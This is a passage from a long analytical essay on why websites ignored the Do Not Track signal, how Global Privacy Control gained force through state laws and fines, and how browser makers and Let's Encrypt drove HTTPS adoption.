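Roy Fielding, an Adobe scientist helping to write the specification, responded with a patch that made Apache, the server software behind about 60 per cent of websites, ignore the header when it came from Internet Explorer 10. In The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012), Fielding argued that the signal protected nobody unless the recipient believed a person had chosen it. Since "DNT: 1" looks the same whether a person or Microsoft selected it, the patch also ignored the wishes of Internet Explorer users who did object to tracking. Fielding blamed Microsoft for that. Critics replied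 that the draft's sentence about user choice had appeared only after Microsoft released a preview of Windows 8. The patch was due to enter the next version of Apache unless another developer reversed it, according to MediaPost's *New Apache 'Patch' Nixes Microsoft's Do-Not-Track Setting*.

The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations representing more than 5,000 companies, took the same position as Fielding in October 2012. Its *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* called the default "browser-manufacturer choice" and told members that they need not honour it. The alliance already had bodies that policed its privacy code, and by its account every company they had caught breaking the code had changed its ways once notified. It chose not to have them penalise companies that ignored the signal.

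The objection to the default is partly right, because a signal that everyone sends is weak evidence of what any one person wants. But most people keep the default settings, and a user who never changes them hasn't chosen to be tracked either. Whichever default a software company picks, it decides for most users.

Some privacy advocates had accepted the advertisers' position that browsers should ship with the signal off. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy told the group in June 2012 that he supported this as part of a set of compromises. Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau later accused him of bad faith, because a newspaper had since quoted him as promising a "bloody" fight if the industry ignored Microsoft's default. Chester (2012) answered that he had offered to discuss the default in return for stronger privacy rules, such as a ban on cookies that identify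 a single browser. He accused the alliance of trying to derail the talks, and pointed to its recent proposal to treat all marketing as an acceptable use of data.

### What honouring the signal would have cost

In a hypothetical example, an advertising network earns 100 a year when it tracks everyone, and an untracked advertisement brings in half as much as a tracked one. If 10 per cent of users send the signal and the network honours it, the network earns 90 from the users it still tracks and 5 from the rest, so it loses 5. If a browser sends the signal by default and the share rises to 40 per cent, the network earns 60 from tracked users and 20 from the rest, so it loses 20.

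Suppose that honouring the signal also earns the network goodwill worth 2. By the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF*, the network will honour it only if the expected penalty for refusing is at least 3 in the first case and 18 in the second. The only foreseeable penalty is that Congress might respond by requiring consent before any tracking. If 80 per cent of users then refused consent, the law would cost the network 40.

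| Share of users sending the signal | Cost of honouring it | Goodwill | Expected penalty needed | Increase in the chance of a law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7.5 percentage points |
| 40% | 20 | 2 | 18 | 45 percentage points |

In 2011, with the FTC pressing for action, an advertiser might have believed that refusal would raise the chance of a law by 7.5 points, but an increase of 45 points was hardly credible. At least on these numbers, the default therefore turned a modest concession into one that no plausible threat could justify. If the threat disappears, the network does best by ignoring the signal even at 10 per cent.

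The calculation also overstates the threat because it treats the industry as one company. A single network's refusal would barely change what Congress did, and the resulting law would also bind the networks that had cooperated. Each network gains by refusing and leaving the others to satisfy Congress, which is a temptation problem.

Adoption figures show why a change of default alarmed the industry. More than 16 million people visited the alliance's opt-out pages between 2010 and October 2012, but just over 1 million used them to make a choice. All versions of Internet Explorer together still had more than half of the desktop browser market in early 2014.

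All six people Tene and Hughes interviewed called Microsoft's decision a catastrophe for the talks, including two officials whose experience came from similar negotiations elsewhere. Tene and Hughes seem less sure how much it changed. They write in one place that the group would have been in relatively good shape without such outside shocks, but in another that the process was already stagnant.

In April 2015 Microsoft announced that it would stop turning the signal on by default, because websites could otherwise argue that it did not reflect the user's preference (Microsoft, 2015). This removed the advertisers' main stated objection, but most websites still ignored the signal. That suggests the default was not decisive, though the evidence is not conclusive, because by then the alliance had left the talks and most of the goodwill was gone.

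### The alliance leaves

In July 2013 the alliance counter-proposed that companies limit how long they kept the exact addresses of pages people had visited, but still be allowed to collect and use presumed interests, such as "interested in travel". Perkins Coie (2013), a law firm, described the proposal as a response to the growing number of users sending the signal. The working group rejected it as the basis for its text.

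The alliance left on 17 September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote that after two years the W3C group had still not defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent, and that the W3C was built for technical questions, not public policy. He accused the co-chair Peter Swire, a law professor, of rejecting the alliance's ideas "out of hand" and abandoning the W3C's procedures. Swire (2013) replied the same morning, listing the meetings and calls the group had spent on those ideas, and said that consumer advocates had complained about the time they took. But he, too, could no longer see a standard that both sides would support. Mayer had already resigned for much the same reason.

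Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reports that some of the alliance's member associations said they would stay in the working group. In 2014 the alliance asked the W3C to abandon the effort (Associations Now (2014)). Almost a year before leaving, the alliance had told its members they could disregard the largest source of signals, so its exit probably confirmed the failure more than it caused it.

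Smaller advertising companies had a better complaint than the one about defaults, because the standard favoured their large rivals. Under the final definition, a company that runs a search engine, an email service and a video site can combine data from all three without it counting as tracking, because it controls them all. An independent network collects data only on other companies' sites, so almost everything it does counts as tracking. Advertisers who wanted detailed profiles would therefore have had more reason to buy from the large companies. Some industry participants told Tene and Hughes that they worried less about privacy advocates than about large rivals using the standard to gain an advantage. Taking part was also expensive. W3C membership cost large companies more than $68,000 and most smaller organisations $7,900, before travel and staff time.

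Chester listed the focus on third parties (companies other than the one the user had chosen to visit) among the compromises advocates had made. A rule that also covered large companies' own sites would have been fairer to the small networks, but it would have cost the industry more overall and given Google and Yahoo stronger reasons to resist.

### Why failure suited the industry

Privacy advocates could change nothing without an agreement, so advertising companies could carry on as before until one was reached. Alexander Hanff, an advocate whom Tene and Hughes interviewed, concluded that the industry's best strategy was to keep missing deadlines while it continued to track people. In the invented example, the network earns 100 if the talks fail and at most 97, counting goodwill, if they succeed.

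Mayer said that advertising groups sent as many participants as they could, mainly to make it very hard for the working group to agree on anything they disliked. In his account, anyone could reopen an issue that the working group had discussed for years. The industry's lawyers and lobbyists attended on salary, while many of the advocates gave up their own time.

Tene and Hughes object that Hanff treats the industry as a single body when its members were competing hard with one another. They are right about the competition, but it doesn't weaken the argument much, because companies that disagreed about which deal would be worst could all still be comfortable with no deal. Tene and Hughes also accept that, without a law, companies lost nothing by stalling.

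A law had once seemed a real threat. In February 2012 the Obama administration called for a statutory privacy bill of rights, and Microsoft announced the same month that its advertising business intended to treat the signal as an opt-out. Mike O'Neill, an outside expert in the working group, later recalled that President Obama had asked industry for a solution and said legislation would follow if none emerged. None emerged, but Congress passed no such law. When the alliance told its members to ignore Internet Explorer's signal, two members of Congress accused it of putting "profits over privacy", according to The Next Web's *US Congress' Privacy Caucus says DAA's anti-'Do Not Track' stance* (2012), but they had no penalty to impose.

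The best evidence that pressure could have worked is Mayer's observation that each side became more flexible when something outside the W3C threatened it. Advocates made concessions when Microsoft's default put the talks at risk. The advertising industry hinted at concessions when browser makers looked likely to start blocking trackers themselves. In February 2013, for example, Mozilla announced that Firefox would automatically block third-party cookies. A browser can block cookies without the advertiser's agreement, so browser makers could carry out this threat themselves, which they couldn't do with the threat from Congress.

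By 2018, each party was waiting for another to act. In the comments below W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR*, O'Neill explained that servers ignored the signal because no regulator enforced it, and regulators would not enforce it because it was not a full W3C standard. The W3C would not make it one because browsers had not properly built the feature for exceptions, and browser makers saw no point in building it while servers ignored the signal. The regulators, the W3C and the browser makers faced a coordination problem, since each might have acted if the others had. Server owners did not face this problem, because most would still have lost money by honouring the signal.

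### Seeing a breach without being able to punish it

A user who sent "DNT: 1" couldn't tell whether an advertising network had honored it. Someone with the right tools can see a network place a cookie in the browser, but the network might use the cookie only to count how often it has shown an advertisement. The network handles the data on its own computers, where the user can't see it. Seeing an advertisement for shoes is also weak evidence of tracking, since many people who have never looked at shoes online see one.

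Better detection alone would not have helped much, because companies could openly ignore the signal without penalty. The privacy researcher Olejnik notes that nobody could punish a site for ignoring it, and that Twitter honoured the signal at first but later publicly stopped. In the rule of thumb, *qF* is zero when *F* is zero, however high *q* is.

California tried something close to this. In September 2013, the month the alliance left the W3C, the state's governor signed AB 370, which took effect in January 2014. Under the law, websites that collect personal information about people's activities over time and across different sites must disclose how they respond to Do Not Track signals and whether other companies may collect such information on their pages. The law does not require them to honour the signal, so a company can comply by stating in its privacy policy that it takes no action,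 and many did. Users who read that statement learn that the site ignores the signal, but they can do little about it except stop using the site.

In August 2023 the regional court in Berlin ordered LinkedIn to stop telling users that it did not respond to Do Not Track signals. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations had sued over the statement, which the court found misleading because it implied that the signal had no legal significance. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people object by automated means to the use of their data, and the court held that a Do Not Track signal can count as a valid objection. O'Neill had argued in 2018 that European law already justified demanding that servers respect the signal, but the W3C's working group had closed more than four years before the court agreed.

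## Global Privacy Control and what a legal duty changed

American advertisers could ignore Do Not Track because no US law required them to honour it. Its successor, Global Privacy Control (GPC), built on an existing legal right. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), passed in 2018, lets residents tell a business to stop selling their personal data, but they had to tell each website separately. In 2020 Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed a browser signal that would make the request automatically. *Technical Report* (2025), a review of web privacy proposals, lists The New York Times, The Washington Post, Mozilla and Consumer Reports among Soltani and Zimmeck's partners.

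### What the signal asks for

When a user turns GPC on, the browser adds the header "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request it sends. The specification, W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), allows no other value. When the setting is off, the browser omits the header, so a site cannot tell a user who turned GPC off from one who has never heard of it. Scripts on a page can also read the setting from the browser. A site may publish a file at /.well-known/gpc.json to declare that it honours the signal. Like Do Not Track, GPC does not block anything by itself.

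GPC is a narrower request than Do Not Track was. With Do Not Track, users asked companies not to follow them across unrelated sites, whatever the companies did with the data. With GPC, users ask a company not to sell their data or share it with other companies, and not to use data from other sites to target advertising. An online shoe shop that receives the signal can still record what a customer looks at and send those records to a firm that stores them on its behalf, but it can't pass them to an advertising network that will use them to choose advertisements on a news site.

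GPC's designers left it to each jurisdiction to define "sell" and "share", which avoided the kind of argument that occupied the Do Not Track working group for years. California's definitions are broad. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) explains that a site is selling data if it installs a free analytics tool and lets it collect visitors' network addresses, because the site gets statistics in return. The CCPA's definition of cross-context advertising also covers targeting across "distinctly branded" websites. A company that owns a search engine and a video site may therefore have to keep their advertising data apart for GPC users, which Do Not Track's final definition did not require. That answers part of the small advertising networks' complaint that Do Not Track favoured their large rivals.

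### The states that require compliance

California's regulations require a business that receives an opt-out signal to treat it as a valid request to stop selling and sharing the user's data. The state's earlier law on Do Not Track required a website only to disclose how it responded to that signal. Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) describe both rules to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), the state's privacy regulator, in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*.

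California has required businesses to honour GPC since January 2021, Colorado since July 2024, Connecticut since January 2025, New Jersey since July 2025 and Oregon since January 2026. Zimmeck and colleagues take these dates from the states' own announcements. *Technical Report* gives four states as of November 2025, before Oregon's duty began. In a letter to state attorneys general, Senator Ron Wyden counts a dozen states whose laws let people use some kind of universal opt-out, but says that only several of the states he was writing to have explicitly recognised GPC.

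The five states acted before the standard was finished. GPC was still a W3C working draft in April 2026, more than five years after California began to require compliance. In the Do Not Track talks, regulators had instead waited for the W3C, which was waiting for browser makers.

According to Wyden, some of the largest US companies honour GPC for every visitor, while others honour it only for visitors they believe are in a state that requires it. The second group provides the clearest evidence that the law matters, because the signal and its meaning are the same whether or not a state requires companies to honour it.

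The law probably doesn't explain all of the difference between GPC and Do Not Track, though. Companies give up less by honouring GPC, because the request is narrower and few browsers send it. GPC also arrived almost a decade after Firefox first offered Do Not Track. By then, many sites ran software that recorded visitors' privacy choices, and they could connect it to the signal. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, who spoke in Zimmeck and colleagues' presentation, counted 223 outside companies whose code reads the GPC setting.

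### Fines in California

The cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in August 2022 after ignoring opt-outs that customers had sent through GPC, according to http.dev's *Sec-GPC*. In August 2026, the state attorney general's office gave CalPrivacy's board a list of example GPC cases. The next case on the list after Sephora came almost three years later, in July 2025, when the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million. The list continues with the retailer Tractor Supply in September 2025, Disney in February 2026 and the school sports broadcaster PlayOn in March 2026. Disney paid $2.75 million, then the largest CCPA settlement, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

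Cases came faster in late 2026. Polaris agreed to pay $910,986 in a settlement that covered ignored browser signals. CalPrivacy had also observed that the company's "Decline All" button triggered a tracking pixel, a small piece of code that reported the visit to Meta. *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) adds that the joint investigation led to Minnesota's first action under its own privacy law. Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million and the clothing company Filson $218,000 for failing to honour opt-outs, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California Opt-Out Fines*. FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million and overhaul some of its privacy controls. The agency claimed that FedEx had shared visitors' data with advertisers without telling them or letting them opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*.

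In the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF*, the law raised the fine, *F*, from roughly zero to a few million dollars. But the chance of being fined, *q*, matters as much. Suppose regulators picked ten of 5,000 covered companies at random each year and fined each of them $2 million. A company's chance of a fine would be 0.2 per cent, and its expected penalty $4,000 a year, which is less than many publishers would lose by giving up targeted advertising. Regulators do not pick at random, however. A well-known company with a one-in-twenty chance of a fine would face an expected penalty of $100,000, plus the embarrassment. Famous companies are therefore likely to comply more often than obscure ones, and overall compliance is likely to be patchy.

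### Declared support and measured compliance

By 5 April 2026, about 388,000 sites had published the gpc.json file, including those of Amazon, Spotify and the National Football League. Zimmeck and colleagues caution that the file doesn't prove a site honours the signal. Publishing it carries less risk than answering Do Not Track did, because a company covered by the law has to comply whether or not it promises to.

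Sites also declare support for GPC in other ways, so the number of files is a poor measure even of how many companies claim to support it. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found 1,350 sites whose privacy policies used GPC-related terms in November 2023, when only 56 sites in the same sample had the file.

Measured compliance started low. In *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that 54 of 464 sites (12 per cent) opted users out when they received the signal.

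*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with a published method. Its automated browser visited 11,708 sites through a Los Angeles internet address in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024. On each site it looked for code from companies that buy or collect personal data, and for privacy strings, short codes a site uses to tell its advertising partners whether a visitor has opted out. It then sent the GPC signal, reloaded the page and checked the strings again. A site passed if every string it used showed an opt-out. The researchers checked the tool by hand on 100 sites and found no errors.

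In April 2024, 9,760 sites showed evidence of selling or sharing data, and 3,566 of those used at least one of the codes. Of these, 45 per cent passed, compared with 44 per cent in December and 43 per cent in February. Another 45 per cent opted the visitor out through none of their codes, and the rest did so through some but not others. The rise from 12 per cent in 2022 is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two studies chose their sites differently.

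Only 17 per cent of all 9,760 sites passed in April. That figure probably understates compliance, since Hausladen and colleagues estimate that only about half of such sites had enough Californian visitors for the law to apply on that ground. Some sites may also honour the signal in ways the tool could not detect.

Results varied widely between the codes. The table gives the share of sites using each one that showed an opt-out after receiving GPC.

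| Code | December 2023 | February 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie set by OneTrust, which sells consent software | 66% | 67% | 68% |
| US Privacy String, an advertising industry code of four characters | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| Global Privacy Platform string, its more complex replacement | 9% | 13% | 15% |

Some of the failures were accidental. The advertising company Raptive, which manages 192 of the sites, had put its check for GPC in the wrong file, so the check ran too late on a new visitor's first page. Raptive fixed the error after the researchers reported it. Counting its sites as compliant would raise the last figure in the table from 15 to 36 per cent. A regulator that persuades one such company to correct its code can change hundreds of sites at once. Hausladen and colleagues recommend that enforcement start with big publishers.

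Even a site that passed may have shared its visitors' data with other companies. The codes are instructions to advertising companies, which may ignore them, and a site can also send data directly from its own server to a company such as Meta, which the browser cannot detect. Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* therefore examined the advertisements themselves. If a shopper who sends GPC views a product in an online shop and then sees advertisements for it on other sites, the shop has probably sold or shared the data. The study covered 40 online retailers, many of which appeared to ignore the signal.

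A more recent audit by webXray, which tested more than 7,000 popular sites from California, also alleged "industrial-scale noncompliance", PYMNTS reports. It found that consent banners certified by Google failed to stop Google from setting cookies after a user had opted out. But a cookie doesn't prove that the user's data was sold, and webXray profits from finding violations because it sells auditing software to companies and to lawyers who sue them.

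Hausladen and colleagues last crawled sites in April 2024, more than a year before the Healthline settlement, so their figures cannot show whether the recent fines worked. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance as "improving steadily, albeit slowly". Since January 2026, California has also required websites to confirm to users that they have honoured the signal. That should make it easier to notice when a site ignores the signal, although the web designer Jason Grigsby complains in *GPC Opt Out* (2026) that many sites give this confirmation through confusing banners.

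### Browsers must offer the signal from 2027

The duty on websites does little for people whose browsers do not send the signal. Chrome and Safari do not send GPC, according to http.dev. Brave and DuckDuckGo send it by default, while Firefox does so only in private windows. Users of other browsers can install an extension, but they first have to know that GPC exists.

California's AB 566, the Opt Me Out Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025), every browser must include a setting for sending an opt-out signal that a reasonable person can easily find. The law covers phones as well as computers. Browser makers must tell users how the signal works, but they are not liable if a website ignores it, as IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal* notes.

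AB 566 requires browsers to offer the setting but not to turn it on by default, so the number of people who use it may stay modest. In one usability study, 46 of 49 participants said they would turn GPC on if their browser offered it, but people who have just had a privacy tool explained to them are likely to overstate what they would do at home. If many more people turn it on, honouring the signal will cost advertisers more, and the present fines will deter less.

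On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would expressly recognise GPC as a valid signal. The rules would also require businesses to honour it before they load tracking technology used to sell or share data, which would directly affect late checks like Raptive's. The agency is taking comments until 20 January 2027.

### The European proposal

EU law requires websites to get consent before they track people for advertising, which is why Europeans see so many consent banners. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88b of the General Data Protection Regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article would have browsers or similar software automatically communicate a user's choices, including consent, refusal and objection.

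GPC fits only part of that plan. It can express refusal but not consent, and it covers selling, sharing and targeted advertising but not, for example, a site's own analytics cookies. Zimmeck and colleagues point out that without a new rule, a European site can still show a consent banner to someone whose browser has already sent a refusal. A more detailed signal could cover more choices, but an unusual combination of settings would help trackers recognise a browser.

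In June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped Article 88b from its negotiating position after heavy lobbying by media and advertising groups. The groups argued that businesses would be unable to obtain consent effectively and would lose a third of their advertising revenue. IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU* calls this exaggerated. It says that targeted advertisements raise publishers' revenue by only about 4 per cent, and that online advertising has continued without disruption in the US states that adopted GPC.

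The 4 per cent figure concerns publishers, so it does not show what advertising networks would lose. Evidence from the United States is also weak so far, because most people use browsers that do not send the signal. California's browser requirement should provide a better test.

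## HTTPS and the pressure browsers put on websites

No general law required websites to use HTTPS, and most didn't until the mid-2010s. Browser makers then pressured sites to adopt it, much as California's regulators later pressured businesses to honor GPC. Browser makers were well placed to do this because a browser can detect at every visit whether a site uses HTTPS, whereas it can't detect what an advertising network does with data on its own servers.

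### What HTTPS protects and what a site must do

A web page reaches the reader through other people's equipment, such as a café's Wi-Fi router and an internet provider's network. With plain HTTP, anyone who controls that equipment can read the page, see what the reader types into it, or insert their own content. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted channel. Felt, Barnes and colleagues explain in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that outsiders then cannot read or alter the messages, and that the browser can check that it has reached the right server. An eavesdropper may still learn the site's name and how much data it sends. HTTPS also doesn't check whether the site's owner is honest, so a fraudulent shop can use it too.

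The check on the server depends on a certificate, a digital document that ties a site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, or issuer, signs it. To offer HTTPS, a site owner has to prove to an issuer that they control the name, install the certificate on the server and replace it before it expires. If they let it expire, visitors see a browser warning.

### Why most sites held back

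HTTPS certificates were expensive, and installing them was slow and easy to get wrong. In 2015 the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name, according to *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one. A 2013 study found that only 45 per cent of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and about 13 per cent were configured so badly that some visitors could not open the site.

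Many website owners also feared that encryption would slow their pages down. By the 2010s this fear was mostly unfounded, since modern software encrypts data with a negligible effect on speed. The security researcher Helme reports that YouTube found HTTPS improved playback for most viewers because it prevented many streaming errors.

Advertising was a more serious obstacle. Browsers block scripts from insecure addresses on secure pages, so a news site could not switch cleanly to HTTPS until its advertising suppliers had switched. Helme thought this was probably one of the biggest obstacles for sites. He also noted that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as a premium extra, which gave them a reason not to include it for everyone.

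Most of the benefit of HTTPS went to visitors. If an internet provider inserts its own advertisements into a blog, the readers suffer and the blogger may never find out. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes the delay in adoption to "adverse economic incentives" as well as technical complexity. In the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF*, the chance of detecting a site without HTTPS, *q*, was close to 1 from the start, but the penalty, *F*, was zero.

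Costs differed enormously between sites, as two hypothetical ones illustrate.

| | Small blog | Large news site |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | $70 | $400 |
| Labour and lost advertising | $120 | $200,000 |
| Benefit to the site, *b* | $20 | $50,000 |
| Expected penalty needed | $170 | $150,400 |

A free, automatically installed certificate would cut the blog's costs to almost nothing, and the blogger would switch even without a penalty for staying with HTTP. The same certificate would save the news site only $400. Its owner would switch if the advertising suppliers moved first, or if staying with HTTP began to cost the site about $150,000 in lost readers.

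### What changed between 2014 and 2018

| Date | Change | Effect on the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search ranking favours HTTPS sites slightly | Adds a very small *F* |
| From 2015 | Browsers offer HTTP/2 only over encryption | Raises *b* |
| From 2015 | Browsers limit some new features to secure pages | Raises *b* |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | Lowers *c* |
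| April 2016 | Chrome stops giving insecure pages the visitor's location | Raises *F* for sites that use it |
| January 2017 to July 2018 | Chrome labels more and more insecure pages "Not secure" | Raises *F* |

Google described the ranking change as "a very lightweight signal". It could still matter to an online shop whose rival ranked just below it and had already switched to HTTPS.

HTTP/2 is a version of the web's protocol that lets a browser fetch many parts of a page at once over a single connection. The IETF working group could not agree to make encryption compulsory, so the standard it published in May 2015 permits HTTP/2 without it. But the makers of the major browsers supported only the encrypted form, so switching to HTTPS could now make pages load faster on a site with many images.

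Browser makers also reserved new features for secure pages. One was the service worker, a script that can keep a site usable offline. Sites that didn't want service workers lost nothing by staying with HTTP. Chrome put more pressure on sites when it stopped HTTP pages from getting users' locations, because a shop's existing branch finder could stop working unless the shop switched to HTTPS.

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit issuer whose founders came from Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It issues certificates free of charge and without human involvement. The exchange between a website's server and Let's Encrypt follows a protocol called ACME, which the IETF later standardised. For example.org, it could run like this:

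1. Software on the server registers a public key with Let's Encrypt.
2. The software orders a certificate for example.org.
3. Let's Encrypt generates a random token.
4. It sends the token and a list of ways to prove control of the name.
5. The software chooses one, and puts a file containing the token at an agreed address under example.org/.well-known/acme-challenge/.
6. It notifies Let's Encrypt that the file is ready.
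7. Let's Encrypt fetches the file from example.org. A stranger who didn't control the site could not normally have put it there.
8. The software sends a formal signing request with the key that the site will use for HTTPS.
9. Let's Encrypt signs the certificate and sends it back.

The software renews a certificate by ordering another one. Let's Encrypt's certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage this automation, since few people would want to repeat the work by hand every quarter. An attacker who can reroute internet traffic might defeat the proof by intercepting the request in step 7, but other issuers' automated checks have the same weakness.

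A new certificate issuer normally had to wait years to appear on the lists of trusted issuers on people's devices. Let's Encrypt avoided the wait by having IdenTrust, an established issuer, vouch for its certificates, so nearly every browser accepted them immediately. Aas and colleagues contrast this with earlier schemes that needed browsers and servers to change together, including one built on DNSSEC, a system for signing the internet's address records.

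Around 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services. About half of the domain names with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through a plug-in for cPanel, a control panel that many hosts give their customers. Owners of small sites often had to do nothing to get a certificate. Hosting companies' defaults helped HTTPS spread, whereas they had left many artists unable to edit robots.txt.

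The labels came last, starting in January 2017, when Chrome began marking insecure pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number, and Firefox added a similar warning. Chrome extended the label that October to insecure pages where the visitor typed anything, and in July 2018 to every insecure page. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) concede in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people can easily overlook such labels. The pressure may have come more from owners who disliked seeing the label on their own sites than from lost visitors.

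### How fast sites switched

In 2015, 30 to 45 per cent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS, depending on the operating system. By about 2020 the range was 95 to 99 per cent, and it has barely moved since (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). ISRG (2019), which runs Let's Encrypt, reported a similar rise worldwide, from 39 per cent to over 80 per cent in the four years after it issued its first certificates.

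The share of pages loaded over HTTPS overstates how many sites had switched to it. According to Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018), most page views in April 2018 were secure only because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. Felt and colleagues had found the same pattern in February 2017, when 87 per cent of the 100 most popular sites supported HTTPS but only 40 per cent of the top million did. Only 10 per cent of the top million sent visitors to the secure version automatically.

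Even the page-load figure depends on people's browsing habits. Suppose two people search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and both read the same nine insecure pages from the results. The first opens every result in a new tab, so one page load in ten is secure. The second returns to Google after each result and loads its page again, so about half are secure.

### How much each step contributed

Felt and colleagues thought the most popular sites had moved to HTTPS because of public demand and because their operators wanted to use features such as service workers. They credited growth among other sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms, such as Squarespace, that had begun to support HTTPS. This explanation fits the example of the blog and the news site, but they didn't test it. The team came from Google, Mozilla and Cisco, all of which had promoted encryption.

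Aas and colleagues offer better evidence, although they built Let's Encrypt and credit it with "significant growth in HTTPS deployment". They followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019.

| | Sept 2015 | Jan 2016 | Feb 2017 | Jan 2018 | Jan 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites without HTTPS | 62,142 | 56,280 | 48,511 | 30,115 | 20,362 |
| Sites using Let's Encrypt | – | 330 | 8,199 | 18,326 | 30,229 |

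The number of sites without HTTPS fell by 41,780. Even if every site using Let's Encrypt in 2019 had been new to HTTPS, they would account for less than three quarters of that fall. Many were not new, since Aas and colleagues say three quarters of the long-standing sites using Let's Encrypt had previously had HTTPS from another issuer. Most of these popular sites must therefore have got their first certificate elsewhere, presumably often by paying, since the big issuers' prices were the same or higher in 2019. Let's Encrypt mattered much more to small sites, which this sample leaves out.

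The fastest decline came between February 2017 and January 2018, when the number of sites without HTTPS dropped by about 18,400, compared with 7,800 in the previous 13 months. The timing suggests that the first "Not secure" labels contributed, and perhaps that owners were preparing for wider labeling. But hosting companies were also rolling out free certificates that year, and the data don't show how much each factor contributed.

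Support for HTTPS among the top million sites rose from 30 to 40 per cent between April 2016 and February 2017. Most of that rise came before any label appeared, so cheaper certificates are the more likely cause of it.

Pressure from browsers wasn't enough by itself, at least at first. In February 2017, Chrome on Windows loaded 63 per cent of pages over HTTPS in the United States, but only 36 per cent in Japan and 29 per cent in South Korea. Felt and colleagues could not tell whether culture, old equipment or law explained the gap.

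### The last few per cent

Much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers use that address, so no single owner can prove control of it to a certificate issuer. Excluding private sites raises the share of page loads that use HTTPS from 84 to nearly 97 per cent on Linux and from 95 to 98 per cent on Windows. On Android and Mac, the share exceeds 99 per cent.

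Some of the remaining HTTP traffic comes from companies that use an insecure address only to forward visitors to a secure one. Visitors see only the secure page, so they never learn that the first step was exposed. Thompson and colleagues say that many of these companies could switch fairly easily but had never given the problem any attention. Other companies kept a page on HTTP because it had to communicate with a device in the visitor's home, and browsers used to block secure pages from doing that. Chrome now allows it with the visitor's permission.

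In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome 154 would ask permission before opening any public site without HTTPS, starting in October 2026. Chrome 154 reached ordinary desktop users slightly early, on 22 September 2026, with the prompt on by default, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). On 21 October DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that all users had the prompt.

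The prompt is much harder to overlook than a label, and it appears before the browser has sent anything over the insecure connection. Visitors can still continue to the site. After that, Chrome does not show the prompt for that site again unless they stay away for at least two weeks (Pogorelec, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, 2026). Users can also switch the prompt off, though Oberoi sees no good reason to (*Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, 2026).

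In a given week, nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see no prompt, and fewer than 1 per cent see three or more. Google expects prompts to become rarer as more sites switch to HTTPS, but it has not yet published figures showing that the prompt has made sites switch. Chrome is the first browser to turn such a prompt on by default, and Google hopes others will follow.

Google could not sensibly have done this in 2015, when more than half of all page loads were insecure. A prompt before each new insecure site would have driven people to ignore it or switch browsers. By 2026 a prompt annoyed few users and affected only the sites that still hadn't adopted HTTPS. Ivaldi and colleagues' condition for punishment in a cartel, that it must be in the punishers' own interest, also applies to browser makers. As more sites adopted HTTPS, browser makers risked losing fewer users by penalising the rest.

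### How browser makers discipline certificate issuers

HTTPS is only as trustworthy as the worst issuer that browsers accept, because any issuer can sign a certificate for any site. A dishonest or careless issuer could let a criminal pose as a bank. Browsers and operating systems therefore come with lists of trusted issuers, and their makers sometimes remove an issuer that breaks the rules, as the software magazine Increment explains. A removed issuer has almost nothing left to sell, because people visiting its customers' sites would see warnings.

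In 2015 Google discovered that staff at Symantec, one of the largest certificate issuers, had created test certificates for google.com without Google's knowledge. In January 2017 a researcher found more improper test certificates in the public logs where issuers record the certificates they create. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to properly supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called that exaggerated and said the problem involved 127.

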